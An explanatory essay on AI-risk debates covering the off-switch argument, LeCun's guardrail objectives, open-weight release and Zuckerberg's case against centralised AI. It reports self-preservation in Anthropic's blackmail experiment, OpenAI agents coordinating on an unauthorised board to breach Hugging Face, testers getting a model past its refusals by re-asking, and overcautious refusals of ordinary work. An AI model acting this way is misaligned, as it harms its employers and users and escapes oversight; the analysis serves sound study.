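1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee it has no more reason to preserve itself, and people can turn it off.
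2. Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards.
3. Competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective when unexpected bad behaviour appears.
4. Physics limits the power of any machine, and its size and needs expose it to physical attack.
5. A second machine designed only to neutralise a rogue one would win every time with similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

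Short, bounded tasks do reduce the danger, but the robot still has an incentive to protect itself until the coffee arrives, and many customers will want an agent that runs a department for years. A robot whose only objective is fetching coffee also has the same reason to resist having that objective replaced as it has to resist being switched off, because either would stop it from fetching the coffee. Designers would have to make the machine accept correction as well, and check that it does.

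The claim about specialised defenders is the boldest of the five. Specialised programs beat general ones at many narrow tasks, but a defender built for one kind of attack may be useless against another. The attacker can choose when, where and how to strike. Bengio also inferred from one of Russell's remarks that armed defensive machines could themselves be misaligned and leave people worse off. LeCun replied that these systems would be like police with jurisdiction only over AI systems. That restriction is sensible, but it is another objective that somebody has to specify correctly.

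Both men cited Facebook as evidence for their views. LeCun said that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. He presented this as an ordinary case of people noticing a bad side effect and correcting it. Russell said it supported his own argument, because a very powerful platform had run for years on the wrong objective. Both accurately described the same events, which show that intelligent, well-paid engineers do set bad objectives and that a company can replace those objectives if the system cannot resist.

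By the end, LeCun had conceded that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, and that objectives must therefore be updatable. He said the remaining disagreement was about the chance of accidentally building a system that is powerful enough to threaten humanity and has a bad objective that people somehow cannot change. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. The figure was only an illustration, but a 0.1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths, so someone could think LeCun was very probably right and still want a great deal of safety research.

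LeCun's best objection was that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous. Developers trained a system to optimise an objective, he said, and it then carried out its task without regard to that objective. He compared arguing about anything more to debating the sex of angels. Seven years later, the objection is much weaker, because companies give agents a goal, a set of tools and hours to work. It is still a useful caution, because a trained language model doesn't calculate the best route to a fixed goal. Researchers have to test a model to find out how it will behave, because they can't predict this from Russell's theorem.

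### Guardrail objectives

LeCun has since turned his "safeguard terms" into a design. He calls it objective-driven AI, and Globethics' *Safety vs Innovation?* describes it as an attempt to embed safety directly in the system's architecture. It uses the planning procedure of his world models. Besides scoring each predicted outcome for the task, the system would score it against guardrail objectives, which are permanent terms for things such as not hurting people. If T is the cost of failing at the task and G₁ to Gₙ are the costs of breaking each guardrail, the system looks for the actions that minimise

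T + G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ.

LeCun's design has an advantage over today's chatbots. Training makes a language model likely to behave well, but a cleverly worded request can sometimes get around that training. A system built to LeCun's design would check every plan against its guardrails before acting, and a user couldn't remove a guardrail by arguing with the system.

The design leaves two problems open. The guardrails apply to the outcome that the system predicts, so they don't penalize a harm it doesn't predict. Someone also has to translate "don't hurt people" into a score for the system's internal description of the world, which is the coffee problem on a much larger scale. Objective-driven AI would also be much closer to Russell's robot than a language model is, because it would choose each action by searching for the best way to meet an objective. LeCun replied to Russell in 2019 that existing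 systems didn't work like that, but that reply doesn't apply to the systems he now proposes to build.

### The blackmail experiment

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether language models would harm their employer to avoid replacement or to protect a goal. It gave 16 models from several developers, including Meta, the role of "Alex", an agent that monitored email at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In the main test, Alex was instructed to serve American interests. It then read emails showing that the company was adopting a global outlook, and that an executive named Kyle would replace Alex later that day with a system that had the opposite goals. The emails also showed that Kyle was having an affair, which the model could use to blackmail him, although nobody told it to.

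| Model | Developer | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Anthropic | 10% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | about 0% |

A small addition to the prompt raised the blackmail rate for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to 12%. A low rate alone doesn't show that Meta had solved the problem, since a model may avoid blackmail because it fails to see the opportunity rather than because its training taught it better conduct.

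Anthropic contrived this result to a large extent. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic designed these details to make blackmail look like the only option that would work. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic emphasised how far the tests limited the models' choices. Anthropic also said that models preferred ethical means when they had them, and that it knew of no case of such blackmail in real use. So we can infer almost nothing from the 96% rate about how often an agent in an ordinary office would blackmail someone.

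The experiment is better evidence against the claim that safeguards are easy. Most of these models would normally refuse a harmful request, and they often disobeyed direct commands not to behave this way. LeCun could fairly reply that a trained habit or a line in a prompt is much weaker than the guardrails he has in mind. But developers were relying on trained habits and prompts, and all the companies involved had good reasons to prevent their products from blackmailing customers.

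Alternatively, the models may have recognised that the story was far-fetched and played their part in it. To check this, Anthropic asked Claude to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Claude misbehaved more often when it stated that the situation was real. This is only moderate evidence against play-acting, because what a model writes about its situation may not determine its behaviour.

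Anthropic also tested the two pressures separately. Either the threat of replacement or the conflict over goals was enough to produce harmful behaviour, and Anthropic saw no evidence of it when it removed both. The most surprising results came from the version with a threat and no conflict, in which the researchers gave the model no special goal and described its replacement as a better performer with the same priorities. By Russell's reasoning, a model in that position has little to gain from survival, since its successor would do the same work better, yet some models resisted. One plausible explanation is that they had learned from human writing how characters behave when somebody threatens to get rid of them. If so, the experiment shows more than instrumental convergence, and it raises a problem for Zador and LeCun that Russell's argument doesn't, because a machine may be able to imitate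 a survival instinct without having evolved one.

### The incidents of 2026

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) examines the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring system worked, not to steal the answers.

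That finding supports the sceptics on malice. The agents don't appear to have wanted to hurt Hugging Face, to dominate anyone or to survive. But it also fits Russell's warning that a system can do serious harm in pursuit of a dull, harmless-looking goal. LeCun and Russell would probably agree about most of what went wrong, but they disagree about what to expect next time. LeCun blames the insecure sandbox and treats it as a mistake that competent engineers can avoid, yet OpenAI is one of the most experienced developers and had strong reasons to build a secure one.

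The timing of the attack is a problem for the idea that people can always turn a machine off. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. It then moved to contain them. OpenAI did not shut the agents down for a week because nobody there knew there was a reason to.

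Still, people did recover from the Hugging Face breach. It fits reasonably well with LeCun's 2019 comparison of AI to early jetliners, some of which lost their wings before engineers learned to build them properly. Bengio countered in the same discussion that as systems become more powerful, each mistake does more harm and leaves less time to react, so learning from accidents becomes less safe even if it has always worked before.

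Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that one of Meta's own models hacked another company days before Zuckerberg published his August essay in favour of open-source AI. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, counted at least three recent cases of AI models hacking other companies. He asked what made Meta think that it or anyone else could control something far more capable.

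Aguirre's question is fair, but three break-ins don't show that control is impossible. Chan and Ortutay do not describe the instructions Meta's model was following or whether it resisted being stopped, so readers can infer little about motive from its case. The case does make it harder to blame the problem on one careless company. Meta's chief AI scientist had once thought this kind of failure easy to prevent, asking why anyone would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes.

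### What experts disagree about

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe range from 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to effectively zero (LeCun). Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Their answers formed two clusters. People in the "tool" cluster tended to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a badly behaved one, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the "agent" cluster tended to expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to want researchers to take catastrophic risk seriously.

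These clusters match the argument between LeCun and Russell quite well, but they're looser than the labels suggest. Field found that 77% of respondents (78% in the abstract) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both, which is coherent because someone can think the loudest warnings are exaggerated and still want experts to work on the problem. Field also found that 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge and 35% thought that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly.

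Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 21% of the experts knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which understates their familiarity. Among those familiar with the idea, 29% believed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest.

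This explanation probably accounts for only a small part of the disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, or about 5% of the variation in that view. Some of that correlation may exist because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety. Field also gave each participant a short passage to read, one of them by Russell, and opinions hardly changed. LeCun, an extreme example, rejected the argument even after Russell explained it to him directly.

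The sample is also small and uneven. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied, and people interested in safety may have been more willing to answer. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. Their answers differed sharply from everyone else's, which would have made the responses look more like two clusters.

AI Impacts, a research project, has run much larger surveys, with thousands of authors from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field reports that roughly 40% of its respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI progress above 10%. This is better evidence of how common serious concern is than a sample of 111, and it makes it hard to call the concern a fringe view or one held only by the leading companies. But AI Impacts asked mainly about dates and probabilities, so its results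 are less informative about people's reasons. Field also warns that answers from even a few years ago may no longer represent what experts think.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, on which LeCun, Yampolskiy and many other researchers have appeared. They broke each argument into premises and labelled each one as a fact, a forecast, a definition, a value or a claim about cause and effect. Then they paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones to find where the two sides disagreed.

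In the 7,477 pairs with at least one identifiable clash, 40.1% of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 25.7% were about forecasts, 19.0% were about present facts and 11.1% were about values. Koçak and colleagues found that optimists repeatedly used Zador and LeCun's argument that AI lacks the drives behind harmful behaviour because it is designed rather than evolved. That argument appeared in six chains of reasoning, while the claim that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence appeared in ten. The most common argument on the other side was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, which doesn't depend on malice.

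These percentages call for some caution because the guests of one podcast don't represent the field, and the models had to infer at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions. Human coders checked the extracted arguments for a sample of only 30 speakers. The general result is still believable, partly because other researchers have reached similar ones. Bristow and colleagues identify the likelihood of uncontrollable agents as a root disagreement between researchers who focus on AI's present social harms and those who focus on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want.

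Koçak and colleagues traced most of the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy to whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether an ecosystem of well-behaved AI systems could make a serious failure recoverable. Neither man thinks human extinction would be acceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. Evidence about the pace of progress is already coming in. Recoverability is much harder to study, because researchers can rehearse small failures but cannot safely stage one on the scale Yampolskiy fears.

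## Does publishing model weights raise or lower the risk?

People can recover from a failure more easily if someone can withdraw the model behind it, and nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. Advocates of release accept this, but argue that the public copies help protect everyone else. Both sides are mostly discussing misuse.

### The case for release

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) details the benefits of publishing model weights. Its 25 authors include employees of Meta, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Mozilla's AI company, so some sympathy with openness is to be expected, but they also describe the limits of those benefits.

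Researchers need the weights to study how a model works inside. They also need them to repeat an experiment after a company has retired its model, or to run a study that a closed model's filters would block, such as a simulation of abusive speech. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which worries about the release of dangerous models, uses open weights for some of its own safety research, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. For some questions, such as whether a model picked up a bias from its training data, researchers need the data as well as the weights, and few developers publish it.

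Open weights also give users control over the model. A hospital can run it on its own machines without sending patient records to a technology company, and nobody else can change or discontinue the copy it depends on.

Another argument is that outsiders find faults. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, told US senators in a written statement that open source is like peer review, with thousands of people searching for flaws that the community then fixes. This argument fits ordinary software better than AI models. A programmer can read source code and find the faulty line, but nobody can find a fault by reading a model's billions of numbers. Outsiders can still test an open model and report what it does. The bigger difference is that people whose browser has a security hole want the repaired version, whereas somebody who wants a model's help with a crime will keep the unrepaired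 one.

In his August 2026 essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent hacker, that person could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, they would use it to secure their systems. He adds that defenders have more computing power than criminals and so can get more out of the same model. If he is right, publishing a powerful model makes people safer from attack.

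In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's claim is plausible for Google or a national government, but much less so for a small hospital.

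### What the developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to recall the model, monitor its use, ban users or repair its safeguards later. AISI notes that what remains is mostly refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of their hacking tasks, AISI's testers got it to comply without reversing this training, by asking again a few times.

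Closed models are not safe by default either. Kapoor and colleagues point out that customers can strip the safeguards from some closed models by fine-tuning them through the developer's service. Fortune (2026) reports that one of the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released. A developer that keeps its weights private has a chance to intervene, but only if it notices the problem.

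In his Senate testimony of July 2023, Amodei said that open source was good for most sciences and that small and medium-sized AI models had a place in it. He said of the open models released up to then that "the risks are relatively limited", according to the Tech Policy Press transcript, and that he was not sure he objected to them. He did object to where open models were heading, which he called "a very dangerous path". He said there might be ways to publish a model with guardrails that were harder to remove, and he wanted the senators to challenge advocates of openness to find them.

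So Amodei's argument was a forecast about more powerful models. He repeated the distinction in July 2026, when he asked for mandatory safety tests on every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Quartz (2026) reports that he wanted the tests to establish how risky open-weight models are, without assuming that governments should restrict them. He still thought they posed a particular problem because it is "difficult to apply guardrails" to them (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*).

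### Marginal risk

A model that explains how to pick a lock adds little danger if every library has a book on the subject. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. They propose six steps for estimating it, and work through them for automated vulnerability detection, which means using software to find security holes in other software. Their answers, from early 2024, were roughly these:

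1. **Name the threat.** Lone hackers, small groups or states might use a model to find holes they can exploit.
2. **Describe the risk without open models.** Attackers already had automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until something breaks. They also had a natural advantage, since an attacker needs one hole and a defender has to close them all.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Organisations use several layers of protection, search their own systems with the same tools, and pay outsiders who report holes.
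4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded in automating the search with an open model. They also doubted that the developer of a closed model could reliably tell criminals from defenders, since both look for holes.
5. **Ask how easily defenders can respond.** Language models were already making fuzzers more thorough and helping to explain malicious code.
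6. **State the assumptions.** Defenders would go on having better tools than attackers and would invest in using them, and more capable models would not dramatically change the balance.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. But when they applied the same method to fake sexual images of real people, they found considerable marginal risk, because open image models had made these much easier for non-experts to produce and had already caused clear harm.

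Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete by this standard. This means those studies, on their own, hadn't shown an increase in risk. It isn't evidence that open models are safe, though readers sometimes take it that way. Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't deal with dangers nobody has thought of, and that they left AI takeover out of it.

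The low rating for cyber risk now looks out of date. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public but hadn't yet reached users. The model produced attacks on six releases of Firefox for about $1,000 each, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. Researchers, not criminals, did this, so it only partly fills the gap at step 4. But it undermines the assumptions at step 6, because a published fix can reveal the flaw to attackers, who are ahead of the defenders if they can exploit it before the update goes out.

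### How far behind are open models?

The comparison also depends on how far open models trail the closed models people can already use. Researchers usually express this gap as a length of time. For example, if an open model released in June performs like a closed one released in February, it is four months behind.

Epoch AI calculates this from its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The open-weight Kimi K2.6, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly above GPT-5 (August 2025) and slightly below Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). Kimi's uncertainty range, 148 to 159, includes both of those models' scores, so the average over several models is more informative than any single comparison.

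AISI measured models' hacking ability directly, using 70 short tasks of varying difficulty, with five attempts at each, and simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. The attack on one of these networks, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

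| Who measured | What | Period | Open models behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | Open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Published October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | Published October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

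Open models seem to be further behind closed models in hacking than in overall ability. It is less clear whether the gap in hacking is closing. The gap narrowed between 2025 and 2026 in AISI's figures, but Epoch's October figure comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. AISI also warned that its result predicts little about the next few months. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps in April 2026. If the lag of four to seven months held, open models would match them between August and November, but a jump may be harder to copy than steady progress.

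An early test of one candidate, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had mixed results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested it jointly with AISI in July, shortly before the planned release of its weights. Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against 28.5 for the leaders and 11 for GLM-5.2. In a separate test on 41 security holes in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, which the leaders did about half the time. But it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying.

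Attackers can repeat an attack that succeeds one time in ten. If attempts were independent, 22 of them would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. But more attempts won't help if a weaker model always gets stuck at the same step. The simulated networks also had no defenders watching for alarms, and on a real network the first few failures might give the attacker away.

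### If somebody else will publish anyway

Short lags give developers an obvious argument for releasing a model. Suppose that developer A is ready to publish, and that developer B will publish an equally capable model in four months whatever A does. From then on, attackers will have such a model either way. If it allows them to do harm worth h each month, A's release adds at most

4 × h.

Defenders who had nothing as good also get it four months sooner. If they can use those months to fix their systems, A may do more good than harm.

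The calculation is sound, but it is sensitive to what A believes about B. If there is a 70% chance that B publishes in four months and a 30% chance that nobody does so for two years, the expected extra exposure is

0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 24 = 10 months.

A might also bring forward B's next model, because B can study A's weights and build on them once they are public.

The reasoning fails badly when every developer relies on it. Suppose that A, B and C would each hold back if they expected the others to, and that a fourth developer, D, will publish regardless but needs 24 months to catch up. A expects B to publish in four months, so it publishes now and counts four months of added exposure. B and C then publish equal models and count no added exposure, because attackers already have A's. By their own accounts the three have added four months in total, but they have added 24 compared with all holding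 back. Each developer correctly predicted what the others would do, but only because the others were reasoning the same way.

If each developer compares its new model only with the last open one, every release appears to add little risk, and nobody assesses how much the risk has grown over time.

Treating harm as a steady amount per month can also mislead. It may be reasonable for fraud, which consists of many small crimes, but an attack that causes an epidemic needs to succeed only once, and four months could be enough time for that. A head start is also more useful to some people than to others. An attacker can use a new model on the day it appears, while the defender of an old power station may need a year to replace the equipment.

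AISI would rather use the lag to let defenders find and fix security holes with the most capable closed models, before attackers get the same ability without safeguards. A developer that publishes the weights of a model as capable as the best closed ones ends that period. The plan works only if defenders can use the closed models, and Hugging Face found that they sometimes could not.

### Did open models protect Hugging Face?

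Zuckerberg wrote that companies such as Hugging Face had relied on open models "to patch vulnerabilities" during recent security incidents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) supports part of this claim.

After the July break-in, Hugging Face first tried to use commercial closed models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Using AI agents, it reconstructed the attack in hours, work that it says usually takes days. Running the model itself also kept the attack data and the passwords and keys mentioned in the logs inside the company.

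Hugging Face relied on an open model for its investigation. It also closed the holes the attackers had used, but it doesn't credit any model with that. Zuckerberg's claim about patching therefore goes beyond what Hugging Face reported, although his wider point about defenders' access is fairly well supported.

Hugging Face added that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Closed developers could solve part of the problem by giving verified investigators a version with fewer restrictions, but that would not help a company that can't send its data to an outside provider.

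### Cyber misuse

For cyber misuse, the answer depends mostly on how a model compares with those people can already download. Publishing a model no better than existing open ones gives attackers little, and its users still gain privacy and control. If a developer published one as capable as the best closed models, attackers would gain several months' progress at once, and the developer could not recall the weights. On present evidence, that would probably raise the risk in the short term, because attackers can use a new ability faster than most organisations can fix their systems.

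Zuckerberg may still be right about the long run. He expects AI eventually to make most of the world's code verifiably secure, which would leave few security holes for a model to find. In the meantime, he proposes that AI companies give the government early versions of new models and help it secure critical systems. That would be useful, but by proposing it he admits that defenders need time before everyone has the same model.

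Nobody has measured how many attacks open models have made possible or how many they have prevented, though these numbers matter most. AISI and CAISI measure what a model can do in a test, and Hugging Face is a single case.

### Biological misuse

The argument that defenders gain as much as attackers is much weaker in biology. A company can use a model to find a security flaw in its software and fix every copy within days, but a new vaccine takes far longer to develop, test and distribute.

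Evidence that models help attackers is also weaker. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei told the Senate that some steps in making a biological weapon required knowledge that nobody could find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing whether AI could supply it. Models at the time did so "incompletely and unreliably", but Amodei saw a substantial risk that in two to three years they would "fill in all the missing pieces" unless developers took precautions. Understandably, he described the research only in outline, so outsiders couldn't check it. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that found models gave no significant advantage over the internet in obtaining the relevant information. They add that information may not be the main obstacle.

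Laboratory skill might be a bigger barrier, and the best test of that is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues. Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer, or were brief. This was the largest public randomised trial of its kind in a real laboratory, and the researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who had been given AI help. On the main measure of success, novices with language models did not do significantly better than those without.

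The trial's result is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot from 2025 could turn a beginner into a competent virologist. It doesn't rule out a modest benefit, and it provides little evidence about people who already have training. It also counts against Amodei's timetable, but not decisively, because his two to three years ran until July 2026 and the trial used models from mid-2025.

Open models have since moved past that level. On Epoch's general index, Kimi K2.6 scores above o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the leading closed models of mid-2025, which both scored about 147. The index isn't a test of biology, and Kimi's lead is within the margin of error. But people can now download models at least roughly as capable as the best available during the trial, and the trial can't show what a novice could do with the next generation.

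Zuckerberg recommends humility because there are few precedents. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He would rather control dangerous materials than knowledge, and speed up the approval of treatments. If harmful examples begin to emerge, he says, "we should adjust our strategy". Controlling materials is sensible whichever side is right about open weights. But it makes much less sense to wait for harmful examples once a model's weights are public, because the people causing the harm will already have copies that the developer cannot take back.

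For biology, the trial gives little reason to think that publishing models of mid-2025 ability was dangerous, but it does not show that later models would be safe to publish. Amodei's proposal to test a model before its release fits this situation better than a general rule for or against open weights. Such a test would have to start by removing the model's safeguards, since anyone who downloads it can do the same.

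## Is concentrated control the greater danger?

Whoever runs a safety test that can block a release gains some power over who may use AI. Mark Zuckerberg thinks such power is the main danger. Axios' *Zuckerberg* reports that shortly before he published his August 2026 essay, he said he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks other people discuss.

He had been making this case since late July. He told the New York Times that other labs' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that developing the technology under tight control would amount to "abandoning our values", according to Mint's *Meta chief Mark Zuckerberg slams AI rivals over tightly controlled development*. He did not name OpenAI or Anthropic. In a Wall Street Journal op-ed published the same day, he warned that if only a handful of institutions had superintelligence, they would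 "inevitably exercise a controlling influence over economics, science, and politics". Gazetteer SF's *Asshole shrugged* quotes this line with scorn. Battelle's *The Valley Is Terrified of AI* (2026) points out that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Alex Karp of Palantir had recently given similar warnings about the leading labs.

### The argument in the August essay

Zuckerberg's safety argument is scattered through the 6,500 words that Meta published as *The Future is for Everyone*. It comes down to five steps:

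1. People's values conflict, and there is no single correct account of the best life.
2. A single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others', so it could not be benevolent to everyone.
3. People with concentrated power have rarely used it for everyone's good, however enlightened they were supposed to be.
4. People and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check when power is balanced between them.
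5. So the safest course is to give everyone a superintelligence and let each person direct it.

He supports the fourth step with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side can often afford much better representation. He makes the same argument for giving everyone a superintelligent hacker.

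Zuckerberg accepts most of the dangers that the warning labs describe. He mentions cyberattacks, biological weapons, lost jobs, government surveillance and tyranny, and the possibility that AI itself could endanger humanity. He also expects people to be using superintelligence within a few years. His view of what might happen is closer to Amodei's than to LeCun's, and he disagrees with Amodei mostly about the remedy. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

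### Howard's earlier version

Jeremy Howard had made much of this argument three years earlier. On 30 May 2023, the day the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks from a technology tend to come from the people who control it. Six weeks later, Howard (2023) applied the idea in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* to the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. The white paper, many of whose authors had connections to OpenAI and Google, proposed safety standards for the most capable models, with licensing as one way to enforce them.

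Howard starts from the claim that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, whether a pen, a computer or an AI model, will never do harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to keep the public away from the full model and allow only a narrow service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company can still alter the full model, study it and use it to build better ones, so their lead grows. Everyone who wants money or power then has a strong reason to steal the weights, or to get a senior job at one of the companies or at the licensing body. The result is a society of "haves" and "have-nots", in which the haves could become more powerful than any state. Howard calls this the Dislightenment, because it would reverse the Enlightenment's bet on trusting ordinary people with education and the vote.

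He also worried that a company whose secret model stood between people and everything they read could shape their beliefs and censor whatever it chose. LeCun showed a similar distrust of a few firms in November 2026, when he accused Amodei of wanting open models banned so that Amodei could stay in control.

The disaster Howard describes happens only if AI becomes enormously powerful. He says that if AI stops well short of superintelligence, licensing would at worst be unnecessary and might lead to some regulatory capture (regulation that ends up serving the firms it regulates). So anyone who thinks language models are a dead end has little reason to fear that they will cause this disaster, though a few companies could still use quite ordinary AI to control what people read.

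An incident has since weakened one of Howard's premises, that developing a model can't be harmful because models can't cause harm without being used. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and one of the models involved had not been released. Howard could answer that a test is a kind of use, but then rules about use would also have to apply inside the labs, long before any product exists.

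### Can one system serve everyone?

People's values plainly conflict, but less follows from this than Zuckerberg thinks. If half the people in a valley want a dam and half don't, no machine can please them all. Giving each resident a superintelligent agent doesn't help, because the dam still either gets built or doesn't, and half the valley loses. People settle conflicts like this through votes, courts and markets, so the conflicts are a good reason to want fair institutions but a weak reason to want many superintelligences.

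People with different values also agree about a great deal. Almost nobody wants an engineered epidemic, and almost nobody would object to a model that refused to help cause one. Zuckerberg complains that one leading model wouldn't help write a letter to a school's prospective parents, on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. If that is accurate, the developer had trained the model to refuse far too readily. The example supports fewer refusals on questions where reasonable people differ, but it has no bearing on refusing to help with mass murder.

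Zuckerberg wants an agent to share its user's goals, within "important legal and safety boundaries". Someone has to set those boundaries for all users, including those who don't want them. In *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality*, Austin (2026) asks what happens when a user values bullying, or wants a strategy for oppressing a community. Austin, who was Meta's vice president for civil rights until March 2025, adds that the company's open models don't have to meet even its weakened standards for speech on its own platforms.

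The historical premise is the best supported of the five, at least as a generalisation about people ruling other people. But free societies still let only a few people control armies and nuclear weapons, and try to keep those people under the law. Zuckerberg proposes something similar for AI. He wants police and soldiers to have more computing power than criminals, and in some cases more advanced models, so that defenders always have the advantage. That is sensible, but it relies on a state with superior AI not abusing it, rather than on a balance among equals, and he names government tyranny as a danger too. His protections against that are a private mode for personal agents that even Meta cannot read, and a rule that governments should restrict people's access only when truly necessary. Both would help, but a government would have to respect them.

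### Lawyers for everyone

The lawyer example works because two well-matched lawyers help a court find the right answer, and the court then enforces it. No court hears from a hospital's agent before an attacker shuts down the hospital's computers. Also, in biology, defence is so much slower than attack that two equally clever opponents are not in equal positions.

Zuckerberg's plan also wouldn't give people equal lawyers. Meta would offer a free version, and anyone who wanted more computing power would buy it in a continuous auction. He says the auction would direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable, but an auction measures value by what people can pay. A landlord with $10,000 to spend on a dispute could buy 1,000 times as much computing power as a tenant with $10. Extra computing probably brings diminishing returns, so the landlord's case wouldn't be 1,000 times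 better. The tenant might also be much better off than she is now without a lawyer, but that wouldn't balance the power between them. Austin notes that a third of the world's people have no internet access.

### How good would defence have to be?

Suppose that a country has 1,000 important computer systems, each secure with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that every one is secure is

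0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004.

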